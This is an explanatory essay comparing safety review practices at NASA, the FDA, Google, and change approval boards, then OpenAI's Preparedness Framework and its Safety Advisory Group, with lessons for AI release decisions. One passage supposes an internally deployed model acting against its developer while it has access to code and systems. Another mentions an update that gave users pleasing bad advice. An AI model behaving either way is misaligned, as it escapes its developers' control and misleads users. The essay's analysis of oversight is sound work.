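The Rogers Commission's findings challenge her account. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its advice "to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to keep potentially serious problems to itself. Marshall had also broken a rule by not reporting the launch constraint. Some engineers never accepted the damage as normal. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a joint failure could cause "loss of human life", and in October a colleague began a report on the delayed repair work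 with the word "HELP!"

Yet even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with flying in normal temperatures. Vaughan's account therefore explains well why the shuttle kept flying with a known fault. It is less convincing about the final night, when the engineers did object and managers, with their customer on the call, overruled them. Gradual acceptance of a fault and pressure to launch also need different remedies. Limits that nobody can quietly relax help against the first, while reviewers who don't depend on the customer or the schedule are better placed to resist the second.

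### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the failed booster joint, moved control of the shuttle programme to its Washington headquarters and set up a safety office there. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), that office never received the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. Each space centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. The programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident, while NASA tied the launch schedule to the needs of the International Space Station.

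This time the fault was in the foam insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank. Pieces often broke off during launch and hit the orbiter, although the design requirements did not allow it. The orbiters kept returning with repairable damage, and managers came to treat the strikes as a matter of maintenance between flights. In October 2002, a large piece of foam struck one of the boosters. NASA didn't classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly and later postponed the deadline for explaining it until after Columbia's mission.

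Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers who studied the launch film wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to supply. They made three requests, but managers did not pursue them. The chair of the Mission Management Team looked for a formal requirement for the pictures, found none and let the matter drop. Without pictures that could have settled the question, the engineers had to argue that the wing might be badly damaged. On 1 February, Columbia broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, because the foam had made a hole in the wing. This failure to collect evidence differed from NASA's failure in 1986, when it did not analyse data it already had.

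The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It found that schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned by 2003. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that safety staff had frequently accepted critical risks without analysis to support them.

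One of the board's main remedies was an *independent technical authority*, a body outside the shuttle programme that would control technical requirements and decide on every waiver. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint under this arrangement. The board also wanted the authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, so that a programme could no longer make a hazard look routine by reclassifying it. But an independent body would still depend on the programme for much of its information, so independence alone would not have produced the missing pictures of Columbia's wing.

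### STS-121

NASA gave the role of technical authority to its chief engineer. In June 2006, the readiness review for STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia, was a difficult test of this new arrangement. On the first flight, a large piece of foam had again come off the tank but missed the orbiter. NASA had removed the section of foam it came from but had not yet redesigned the ice/frost ramps, smaller pieces of foam that covered brackets on the tank and could also break off.

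Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, both recorded a "no-go" and wanted new ramps before the flight. NASA's hazard assessment rated a catastrophic loss caused by the ramps as probable over the remaining life of the programme. But neither man tried to block the launch. They believed the danger was mainly to the vehicle, because the crew could inspect it in orbit and, if it was too badly damaged to land, wait on the space station for rescue.

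Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their objections and decided to launch. He doubted that the risk was as high as its rating, and he was willing to risk losing an orbiter because he too thought that the crew would have a refuge. He also wanted to test the tank with one major change before making another. Finally, the shuttles were due to retire in 2010, and a long delay would have squeezed the remaining station flights into less time and increased the pressure to launch them.

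Griffin's argument about the schedule was reasonable, but a manager could use it to justify almost any launch. The refuge also would not have helped if foam had destroyed the shuttle during launch, and a rescue would have required another shuttle whose tank had the same ramps.

The shuttle Discovery launched on 4 July 2006 and returned safely. One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as 24 earlier flights had not shown that Challenger's joints were safe. But his decision process was clearly better than the one in 1986, when the officials in charge did not know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. Scolese and O'Connor put their dissent on the record, and Griffin explained publicly why he disagreed. Like the leaders of an AI company, he could overrule his reviewers, but he knew what they had advised and took responsibility for rejecting it.

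## Drug approval deadlines and scheduled safety reports

NASA's reviewers worked under pressure from a launch schedule, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, has a deadline for the review itself. Medicines also go through scheduled reviews for as long as they stay on the market, because clinical trials are too small and too short to reveal every rare or slow harm. Since 2008, researchers have argued about whether the FDA's deadline makes approved drugs less safe.

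### The review clock

Until 1992, the FDA faced no time limit on its reviews of new drugs, and critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the ones it rejected. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines that ran from the date a company submitted its application. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months to review a standard drug. After 1997, the deadline for standard drugs became ten months. The agency aimed to decide 90% of applications on time.

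No law required the FDA to meet the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, but missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. A late drug no longer counted towards the target, however late it was. The FDA therefore had a much stronger reason to finish a standard review in month twelve than in month thirteen. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which benefited patients waiting for treatment.

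The deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate in month six was about eight times the rate in month four. By month eight it had dropped almost twelvefold. Standard drugs had a similar peak in month twelve, and when their deadline moved to ten months, approvals in month ten rose sharply. Drugs submitted before 1992 had no such peaks. This pattern is hard to explain except by the deadline.

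### Drugs approved just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the first deadline with drugs that it approved earlier or after the deadline. It counted a withdrawal from the market or a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label, as a severe safety problem. Such problems occurred in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others, so the odds were roughly five times as high for the near-deadline drugs.

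The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that Douglas Throckmorton, the FDA's deputy director for drugs, also said the agency approves most new drugs on or shortly before the deadline. If so, last-minute approval was normal and hardly a sign of unusual haste.

Carpenter conceded some of the errors but said that the FDA's own records had missed many boxed warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, which lowers the odds ratio to about 3.4. Those percentages correspond to only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If three of those 13 had really been approved outside the two-month window, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so a few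 corrections to approval dates or missing warnings could change the finding.

The 2012 paper used a longer record of 337 drugs and adjusted for each drug's target disease, novelty and priority status, and for the company's experience. The ranges below follow from its standard errors.

| Outcome after approval | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
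| New boxed warning | 3.3 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times the number | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.5 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The figure for withdrawals is the most alarming and the least certain, because few drugs are ever withdrawn.

Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the harm came from the final weeks of the review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff worried that they had too little time for both, according to a 2003 survey by the US health department's inspector general. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee, though there was weaker evidence that this was especially true of drugs approved just before the deadline. If this explanation is right, many of the later warnings corrected hurried labels on drugs that the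 FDA was right to approve.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, economists at the agency, objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and that its data contained several clear errors. With their own data and controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

FDA officials re-examined the question using more than 200 small-molecule drugs submitted since November 1997 and launched before 2010. Eleven were later withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that closeness to the deadline predicted neither outcome. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid such events with the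 data they currently receive. This conclusion goes further than the result allows, because a study with only eleven withdrawals could easily miss even a large effect. The study also considered only information that is easy to quantify, which excludes how carefully reviewers read the application.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the same year. They followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% had at least one safety event after approval and that near-deadline approval was associated with a significantly higher rate. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. The larger number of events gave this study a better chance of detecting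 a difference, but three withdrawals are too few to show much about withdrawals in particular. The study also included biologics, which had more safety events than other drugs and which the FDA officials had left out.

### What survives the dispute

Both sides accept that approvals cluster just before the deadline. A link between these approvals and later warnings is plausible and has appeared in more than one set of drugs, but it depends on how researchers classify the drugs and what they adjust for. The case that deadlines cause withdrawals is weak.

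Selection could explain at least part of the link, because the FDA does not assign approval dates at random. Reviewers may finish the easy cases early and spend all the available time on drugs with a worrying trial result. Those drugs would have more safety problems later even if nobody had rushed. The comparison group also contains drugs that missed the first deadline, and some of them will have had a further round of questions and new data before approval. Extra scrutiny could have made them safer, or the delay could be a sign that they were riskier to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues matched drugs on their recorded characteristics to reduce these problems, but acknowledged that matching can't remove unrecorded differences.

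Year-end approvals offer a somewhat cleaner test, because the time of year has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than double the average for other months. No formal target explains this; the FDA, for example, reports its output for a year ending in September. Drugs approved in December were associated with more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, particularly when regulators had approved few drugs earlier in the year and had more catching up to do.

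Cohen and colleagues checked whether the December drugs differed from the start. They were no more novel than others, and companies had not timed their applications to produce a December decision. Adjusting for disease, market size and priority status did not remove the difference either. The study is the best evidence that haste itself does harm, but it concerns informal deadlines and relies on adverse event reports, which are more numerous for popular drugs. It also does not show that patients are worse off overall, because it could not measure how much they benefited from the drugs, and a regulator that is usually too cautious might do some good by hurrying.

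Speed also seems less of a problem when it comes from better preparation. The FDA's breakthrough therapy programme, launched in 2012, gives companies advice from senior officials while they are still designing their trials. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a think-tank summary of an economic study, reports that the programme cut late-stage development times by 23% and that its drugs were as safe after approval as similar ones. Most of the time was saved before the FDA had the finished application, so reviewers did not have to rush at the end.

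The FDA could meet its deadline by refusing a drug as well as by approving it, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that the deadline favored approval in practice, because everyone can count a regulator's approvals at once, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also press for approval. An AI company that compresses its testing before a launch faces stronger pressure to approve, because it earns money from the product it is reviewing. Among other remedies, Cohen and colleagues propose putting drugs approved in a rush into a "holding tank" for a second review before the final go-ahead, which would suit an AI company too.

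### Reports after approval

Once a medicine is approved, the company selling it writes a regular *periodic benefit-risk evaluation report* under ICH E2C(R2), a guideline that regulators and the drug industry agreed internationally in 2012. The schedule normally runs from the medicine's "international birth date", the day any country first approved it, so that companies selling the same substance in many countries can work to the same dates.

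Each report has a *data lock point*, the date on which the company stops collecting evidence for it. The company then has 70 days to submit a report that covers up to a year, or 90 days for a longer period. Because the cut-off is fixed, the regulator knows exactly what evidence the conclusions rest on. Important information that turns up while the company is writing goes in a separate section for late-breaking information. Anthropic's Risk Reports on its AI models have a coverage date that serves the same purpose as the data lock point.

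The company first sets out new information on how many people took the medicine, what trials and published studies found, which suspected reactions people reported, and whether any regulator restricted its use. It then examines possible new risks and reconsiders known ones. The central step, which NASA's managers never had to take with the O-rings, is a cumulative assessment. The company must weigh all the evidence since the first approval, including evidence that the medicine works less well than expected, and judge whether the benefits still outweigh the risks for each approved use. A side effect that looked like chance in each of four half-yearly periods may no longer look like chance when the company counts all the cases together.

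Safety reports become less frequent as experience with a medicine grows. By default, the European Union requires one every six months until a medicine has been on sale for two years, then one a year for two years, and one every three years after that. Regulators can set a different interval for a particular substance. They can also require more frequent reports again when a medicine gets a new use, a new group of patients or a new form, such as an injection in place of a tablet, because past experience may not apply. A regulator may demand a report at any time if a safety concern arises.

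The longer intervals save work, but they can delay the reporting of new problems. A problem that emerges just after a data lock point might not appear in a scheduled report for about eight months in the first phase and 39 months in the last. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that, of 52 cancer drugs the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020, 36 later prompted a safety action, usually a new warning on the label. The median time to the first action was 2.2 years, and a quarter of the 36 drugs took at least 3.8 years. If the drugs had gone on sale as soon as they were approved, more than half of these first actions would have come after the six-monthly reports ended under the European timetable. The FDA had approved these drugs on less complete evidence than usual, so older and better-tested medicines may well need less attention.

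Regulators also look for safety problems between scheduled reports. Doctors, patients and companies send in *spontaneous reports* of suspected reactions, and regulators search the databases for unusual patterns. The totals for the cancer drugs and for Downing's 222 medicines include all safety actions, regardless of what prompted them, so they can't show how many began with a periodic report. It would be hard to separate the contributions of the two sources anyway, because periodic reports reanalyse many of the same spontaneous reports.

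Spontaneous reports can arrive within days, but many reactions go unreported, and a regulator can learn little from a hundred reports without knowing whether a thousand or a million people took the drug. A periodic report comes late but includes an estimate of how many people were exposed. The company must also reach a conclusion about the drug, even if nobody has complained about it. However, the company is writing about its own product, so the report's value depends heavily on how closely the regulator reads it.

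Lengthening the intervals makes sense for a medicine because the molecule stays the same, and each year's patients add to what doctors know about it. An AI developer may change its model several times a year, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which makes experience with earlier versions a less reliable guide to the current one. For such a product, the length of the interval matters less than the rule that shortens it again after a significant change.

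## Software launch checklists and change approval boards

Unlike a medicine, an online service may change several times a day, so software companies rely less on a long review before release and more on noticing faults quickly and undoing the changes that caused them. Companies that offer AI models over the internet have adopted much of this approach. In surveys, software teams that need an outside committee's approval deliver more slowly and report no fewer failures. These findings seem to support the approach, but the surveys are weaker evidence than their reputation suggests, and they cover products whose faults a company can usually undo.

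### Google's launch reviews

In Google's early years its engineering staff doubled annually, and new teams kept repeating the launch mistakes of older ones. A few experienced engineers volunteered to advise them, and in 2004 Google made this a full-time job, the *launch coordination engineer*. *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping online services running), describes the role. Launch coordination engineers audited new products, coordinated the teams involved and approved launches they judged safe. They belonged to the reliability organisation, so they had a reason to put reliability ahead of a product team's schedule. But Google also wanted them to speed launches up, because some inexperienced reliability staff were too wary of any change. When a team took shortcuts to launch sooner, the launch engineers told the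 people affected what might fail and how likely that was.

Google's launch checklist paired questions with actions. A team that stored persistent data had to set up backups, and a team whose service was open to abuse had to limit how many requests each user could make. The original version from about 2005, which survives as the *Launch Coordination Checklist*, also required teams to work out what would happen if a machine or a whole rack failed.

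Anyone who wanted to add a question to Google's launch checklist had to show that it mattered, ideally by pointing to an earlier launch that had gone badly wrong. At one point, a vice president also had to approve each addition. Once or twice a year, a team member reviewed the whole list for obsolete items. Google shortened it further by building shared tools, so that a single line naming a standard system could replace long sections on limiting traffic. Google kept the list short because engineers tend to sidestep a process they find burdensome, especially when a deadline is close.

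Google used an almost trivial checklist for low-risk launches, such as features that needed no new server programs and would raise traffic by less than 10%. By 2008, low-risk launches made up 30% of reviews. One engineer took 350 launches through the launch checklist in three and a half years, about two a week. Even so, by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service at Google "had become a legend". The company later turned the checklist into a self-service tool, according to *Reliable Launches at Scale* (Kirsch, 2017), a talk by one of its engineers.

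Google's account of these reviews draws on experience and does not test them by comparing failure rates with and without them. Two of its rules also transfer poorly to AI. Learning from disasters works when they are frequent and survivable, but an AI company can't wait for a model to help with a biological attack before it adds a question about biology to its launch checklist. Google also defines a low-risk launch by the load on its machines, but a model update may need no new server program and bring little extra traffic, yet change how the model responds to every user.

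### Staged rollout and rollback

Google rarely releases anything worldwide all at once. Engineers first install a new server program on a few machines in one data centre and watch it for a set period. If it works well, they install it on every machine in that data centre, watch again, and then install it everywhere. The first machines are called *canaries*, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. If the program crashes or malfunctions on them, Google's tools automatically restore the old version. This is called a *rollback*.

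*Feature flags* allow finer control. They are switches in the software that let a company turn on a feature for a small share of users, usually between 1% and 10%, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. Google made its flag systems robust enough that most changes released through them needed no launch engineer, so monitoring during the release replaced part of the review before it.

Suppose a service has a million users and a new feature harms one user in a hundred. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 10,000 people, while a canary release to 1% of users would harm about 100 before the company withdrew it. If the feature harms only one user in 10,000, though, the canary release would harm one person on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would harm no one.

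The company must also recognise the harm when it occurs. Monitoring detects a crashed server within minutes, but bad advice that pleases the user can look like success, as it did in tests of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew.

### Change approval boards

A *change approval board*, or change advisory board, is a committee outside the development team that decides whether a proposed change may go live. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, a blog post by the release software vendor Octopus Deploy, explains that some firms set up boards to comply with financial regulation or to stop anyone from approving their own code. Others do so after a series of failed releases.

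The best-known evidence against these boards comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now at Google Cloud that surveys software staff. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), which draws on DORA's surveys from 2014 to 2017, reports that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures, but their changes were no less likely to fail. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

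DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) examined the question again in a survey of almost 1,000 people. Respondents reported how often their organisations released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what share of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. DORA used these answers to sort teams into four performance groups. The lowest group, with 12% of teams, released between once a month and once every six months, and typically 46–60% of its changes failed, compared with 0–15% in the other groups. Respondents whose organisations required outside approval for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its explanation was that teams facing slow approval save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier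 batches.

The ratio of 2.6 is weaker evidence against heavy approval than it first appears. Two of the four measures concern speed, so a team that must wait for a board will do worse on them almost by definition. And since only 12% of all teams were in the lowest group, a ratio of 2.6 means that at most about 31% of the teams with heavy approval were in that group.

The failure rate can also mislead, because it depends on the size of the batch. If each change has a 1% chance of containing a fault, a release with 10 changes fails 9.6% of the time and a release with 100 changes fails 63% of the time, although the changes are equally good. The larger release is harder to repair, because engineers have to search through 100 changes to find the fault. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) reproduces the effect of batch size in a simulation of teams that write code faster with AI but release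 no more often. The extra speed raised the failure rate by 14% in one simulated team and 38% in another, even though the individual changes were no worse.

DORA's survey design makes it hard to establish causes. The same person described both the approval process and the results at a single point in time, so someone frustrated with a board may have described both too negatively. DORA recruited through email lists, social media and personal referrals, and acknowledges that it mostly reached people already familiar with DevOps, a way of working that favours frequent, automated releases. Some teams may also have a board because they were already doing badly, since DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. It warns that the extra approvals will make matters worse, but one round of answers can't show whether boards cause poor results or follow from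 them.

The figure can't simply be updated from a newer survey, because in 2025 DORA replaced its performance groups with seven team types based on broader measures such as burnout and friction (RedMonk, 2025).

### Evidence from company records

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, studied changes that a sample of 23 firms made in 2019. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), is based on the firms' own records instead of opinions.

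| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Major, usually needing a board's approval | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency, with a shortened review | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |
| All types | Over 1 million | 1.6% |

Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA reasonably questioned whether boards were providing much assurance, but a high approval rate is hard to interpret because teams may fix or withdraw weak proposals before the board meets. The higher failure rate among changes that boards reviewed does not show that boards do harm, because firms send them the riskiest changes. Emergency changes did well despite their hurried review, though engineers may have recorded some new faults under an incident that was already open.

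The FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, which supports DORA's advice. *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018) cites a compatible result from a six-year study, in which releasing changes continuously did not increase failures even as the staff and the code grew. But the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, and that firms relying more on DevOps had slightly more failures, though the sample was too small to settle the latter point. Overall, the evidence supports small releases fairly well. It only weakly supports the claim that boards cause failures, and neither source shows that boards prevent them.

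AI coding tools have since put more pressure on these arrangements. In DORA's 2025 survey, AI adoption was associated with less stable software delivery. Google Cloud (2025) attributes this to a growing volume of changes in organisations without strong automated testing and other controls.

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had named AI-assisted changes as a factor before someone deleted the reference. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, and that its real cause was a system that let a user's error spread too far. The company decided to add temporary "controlled friction" to changes on about 335 critical systems, according to NDTV, which cited Business Insider.

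After two global outages in late 2025, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare spent more than six months making configuration changes safer and limiting how far a failure could spread.

### When a release can't be undone

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues and automated tests check individual changes, with extra scrutiny for risky ones. It leaves boards to weigh in on major decisions that trade speed to market against business risk. Releasing a frontier model is much closer to that kind of decision than to a routine code change, so an AI company can't fairly cite DORA's surveys as a reason to do without a release board. The firms in the FCA's review said major changes failed partly because they couldn't be broken into smaller pieces. A newly trained model presents the same difficulty, because a company can limit who uses it but can't easily release its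 abilities one at a time.

Rollback works best for a hosted model, which runs on servers the company controls. The company can restore the previous version within hours or days, but it can't reverse what users have already done with the model's help, so the value of rollback depends on the type of harm. Suppose one release in ten has a serious fault and a review would catch half of those faults. If the company can't undo any of the damage, the review is worthwhile when the damage from a faulty full release would be more than 20 times the loss from the delay. If staged rollout and rollback would keep the actual damage to 1% of that full amount, the full amount would have to be more than 2,000 times the loss from the delay.

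Published weights, the parameters that let anyone run a model on their own machines, are close to that second case. Google had a milder version of this problem when it launched Android. It could fix a fault in Gmail within hours or days, but it had less control over people's phones, so its launch engineers worked with mobile specialists to decide which checklist questions still applied and what to add. Google could still offer an app update to a small share of phones first, or build in a way to switch a feature off remotely. A developer that publishes weights can do neither, because the first person to download them can share copies with everyone else. Giving the weights to a few users first works as a staged release only while all of those users keep them private.

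Rollback also offers little protection if a model deployed internally acts against its developer's intentions while it has access to the company's code and systems. Switching the model off doesn't remove the code it has already written or recover anything it has sent outside the company. The review for this risk has to happen before any employee gives the model access to those systems.

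## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its releases to 2025

OpenAI runs most of its models on its own servers, so it can withdraw a faulty one. It keeps its most formal review for harms that a withdrawal could not undo. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy from 2023, tracks model abilities that could do enormous damage either immediately or beyond repair. In this review, the *Safety Advisory Group* (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company, examines the evidence and recommends whether to release a model.

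SAG can't block a release, because the chief executive makes the final decision. The best-documented failures of OpenAI's reviews were mostly problems of timing, not wrong conclusions by reviewers. One model reached users before the reviewers had approved it, and another had a launch date before its testers had any results.

### Which releases need a review

Version 2 of the framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* when it makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous. In biology, that means giving someone with only basic training more help in creating a known threat than the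 tools of 2021 could. A model reaches *Critical* when it opens up a new kind of route, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous pathogen. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development, a situation OpenAI first faced in 2026.

The framework requires OpenAI to review every frontier model that it plans to release to the public. OpenAI must also review any *agentic* system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only its own staff use it. A model that has already passed needs a new review if its conditions of use change so much that the old evidence no longer applies, as when OpenAI publishes its weights. Small updates need a new review only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. SAG settles unclear cases.

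The rule for small updates is awkward to apply, because OpenAI can't know that a gain was unexpectedly large without measuring it, and staff who expect nothing unusual have little reason to measure.

The updated framework soon led to a dispute over which models it covers. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model. Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) that the company released GPT-4.1 the same week without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. When security researchers raised concerns about GPT-4.1, OpenAI told CyberScoop that the framework covers only deployments with a "plausible chance" of crossing a threshold that earlier safeguards don't address. This argument is reasonable, since a model weaker than one OpenAI has already assessed is unlikely to cross a new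 threshold. But without published tests, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4.1 is weaker in the capabilities relevant to those thresholds.

### From the tests to a recommendation

Every covered model goes through *scalable evaluations*, automated tests that measure a proxy for a dangerous capability. OpenAI adopted them because it now releases models too often to run slow studies each time. It decides in advance which score would suggest that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Testers then try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, using its most capable settings, the best supporting software, and a version that rarely refuses requests for safety reasons. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

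Staff compile the scores and any caveats into a *Capabilities Report*, and SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can order a *deep dive*, such as a laboratory study, red-teaming by experts or an assessment by outsiders. SAG weighs all the evidence together, so the automated scores alone don't determine its decision. This lets the group correct for a poor test, but it could also let the group explain away an inconvenient score.

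For a model that has reached High, staff also write a *Safeguards Report*. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each with safeguards, present evidence of how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. If the danger is that a user gets help with a biological weapon, OpenAI might claim that the model's refusals withstand attempts to get round them, and cite red-team results. It might claim that its monitors catch misuse before it does much harm, and cite how quickly staff have responded to past alerts. Or it might give access only to people it has reason to trust. If the danger is that the model itself causes the harm, OpenAI might argue that the model's permissions are too narrow for it to do so.

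The two reports together resemble a safety case, but without a numerical limit on risk. OpenAI requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so careful reviewers could read the same report and disagree about whether the model passes.

SAG can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for further tests of them, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. Because SAG must be confident to recommend release, the burden of proof at this stage lies with those who want to release, and inconclusive evidence should lead to more testing.

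The group must also try to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible when a narrow remedy is enough, such as limiting one feature to vetted users instead of delaying the whole model. But it means the reviewers must also consider the company's convenience, which the chief executive will consider anyway. The group's job is to assess catastrophic risk, and its advice would be clearer if it left that trade-off to the person who makes the decision.

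### Reviews after release

The framework includes an urgent track for a severe risk that develops quickly, for instance because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety has changed. SAG processes the report urgently while its chair works with the company's leadership on an immediate response. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), gives an example in which staff discover a much more effective way of prompting and now expect a coming model to reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The urgent track gives the company time to prepare. Neither version sets a deadline for urgent cases or requires OpenAI to suspend a model already in use while the group considers it.

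OpenAI has also promised to re-examine its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. Like the urgent track, this review happens only when something triggers it. The only scheduled review is of the framework itself, which OpenAI must reconsider at least once a year. Unlike a drug company, OpenAI has no set date for reassessing products already in use.

### Who decides

SAG sends its recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to release a model and may accept any residual risk. It appoints SAG's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership may also act without consulting SAG, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A chief executive who disliked the group's advice could therefore ignore it and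 appoint different members the following year.

This arrangement makes one identifiable person responsible and prevents a committee from stopping a release by never finishing its work. It works best when other people can see that the decision-maker has rejected the advice. NASA's administrator publicly explained his reasons when he overruled two recorded "no-go" votes in 2006. OpenAI promises to keep a record of SAG's decisions and reasoning, to give employees a summary on request and to publish its own reasoning for major releases, but it has not promised to disclose when leadership overrules the group.

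The board of directors can in turn reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee, announced in May 2024, can review them and demand reports. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, prepared for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, gave the committee a more direct power to delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee at first but left in September 2024.

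In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated public mission. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained safety commitments before allowing the change. The Safety and Security Committee remained part of the foundation, and it can require further safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and is an observer on the company's board.

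The committee therefore has the veto that SAG lacks. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. As a result, outsiders can't judge how readily it would halt one.

### What OpenAI had promised in 2023

The first version of the framework contained several commitments that OpenAI later loosened or dropped.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
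|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk scored "medium" or lower after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Regular reporting | Monthly report to SAG, leadership and the board | Reports tied to particular deployments |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results and safeguards | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks it warranted and testers are available |
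| Emergency practice | Safety drills, at least yearly | Continuous red-teaming in place of drills |
| The board's information | Papers sent without the board having to ask | Committee has "visibility" and may demand reports |
| Choice of SAG members | By leadership, in consultation with the board | By leadership |

The change in the first row attracted the most attention. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had once ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models. The change is smaller than that suggests, because the old limit applied to the risk after safeguards, whereas "High" now describes a model's abilities before them. The 2023 rules also let OpenAI release a model with dangerous abilities once its safeguards had brought the score down to medium.

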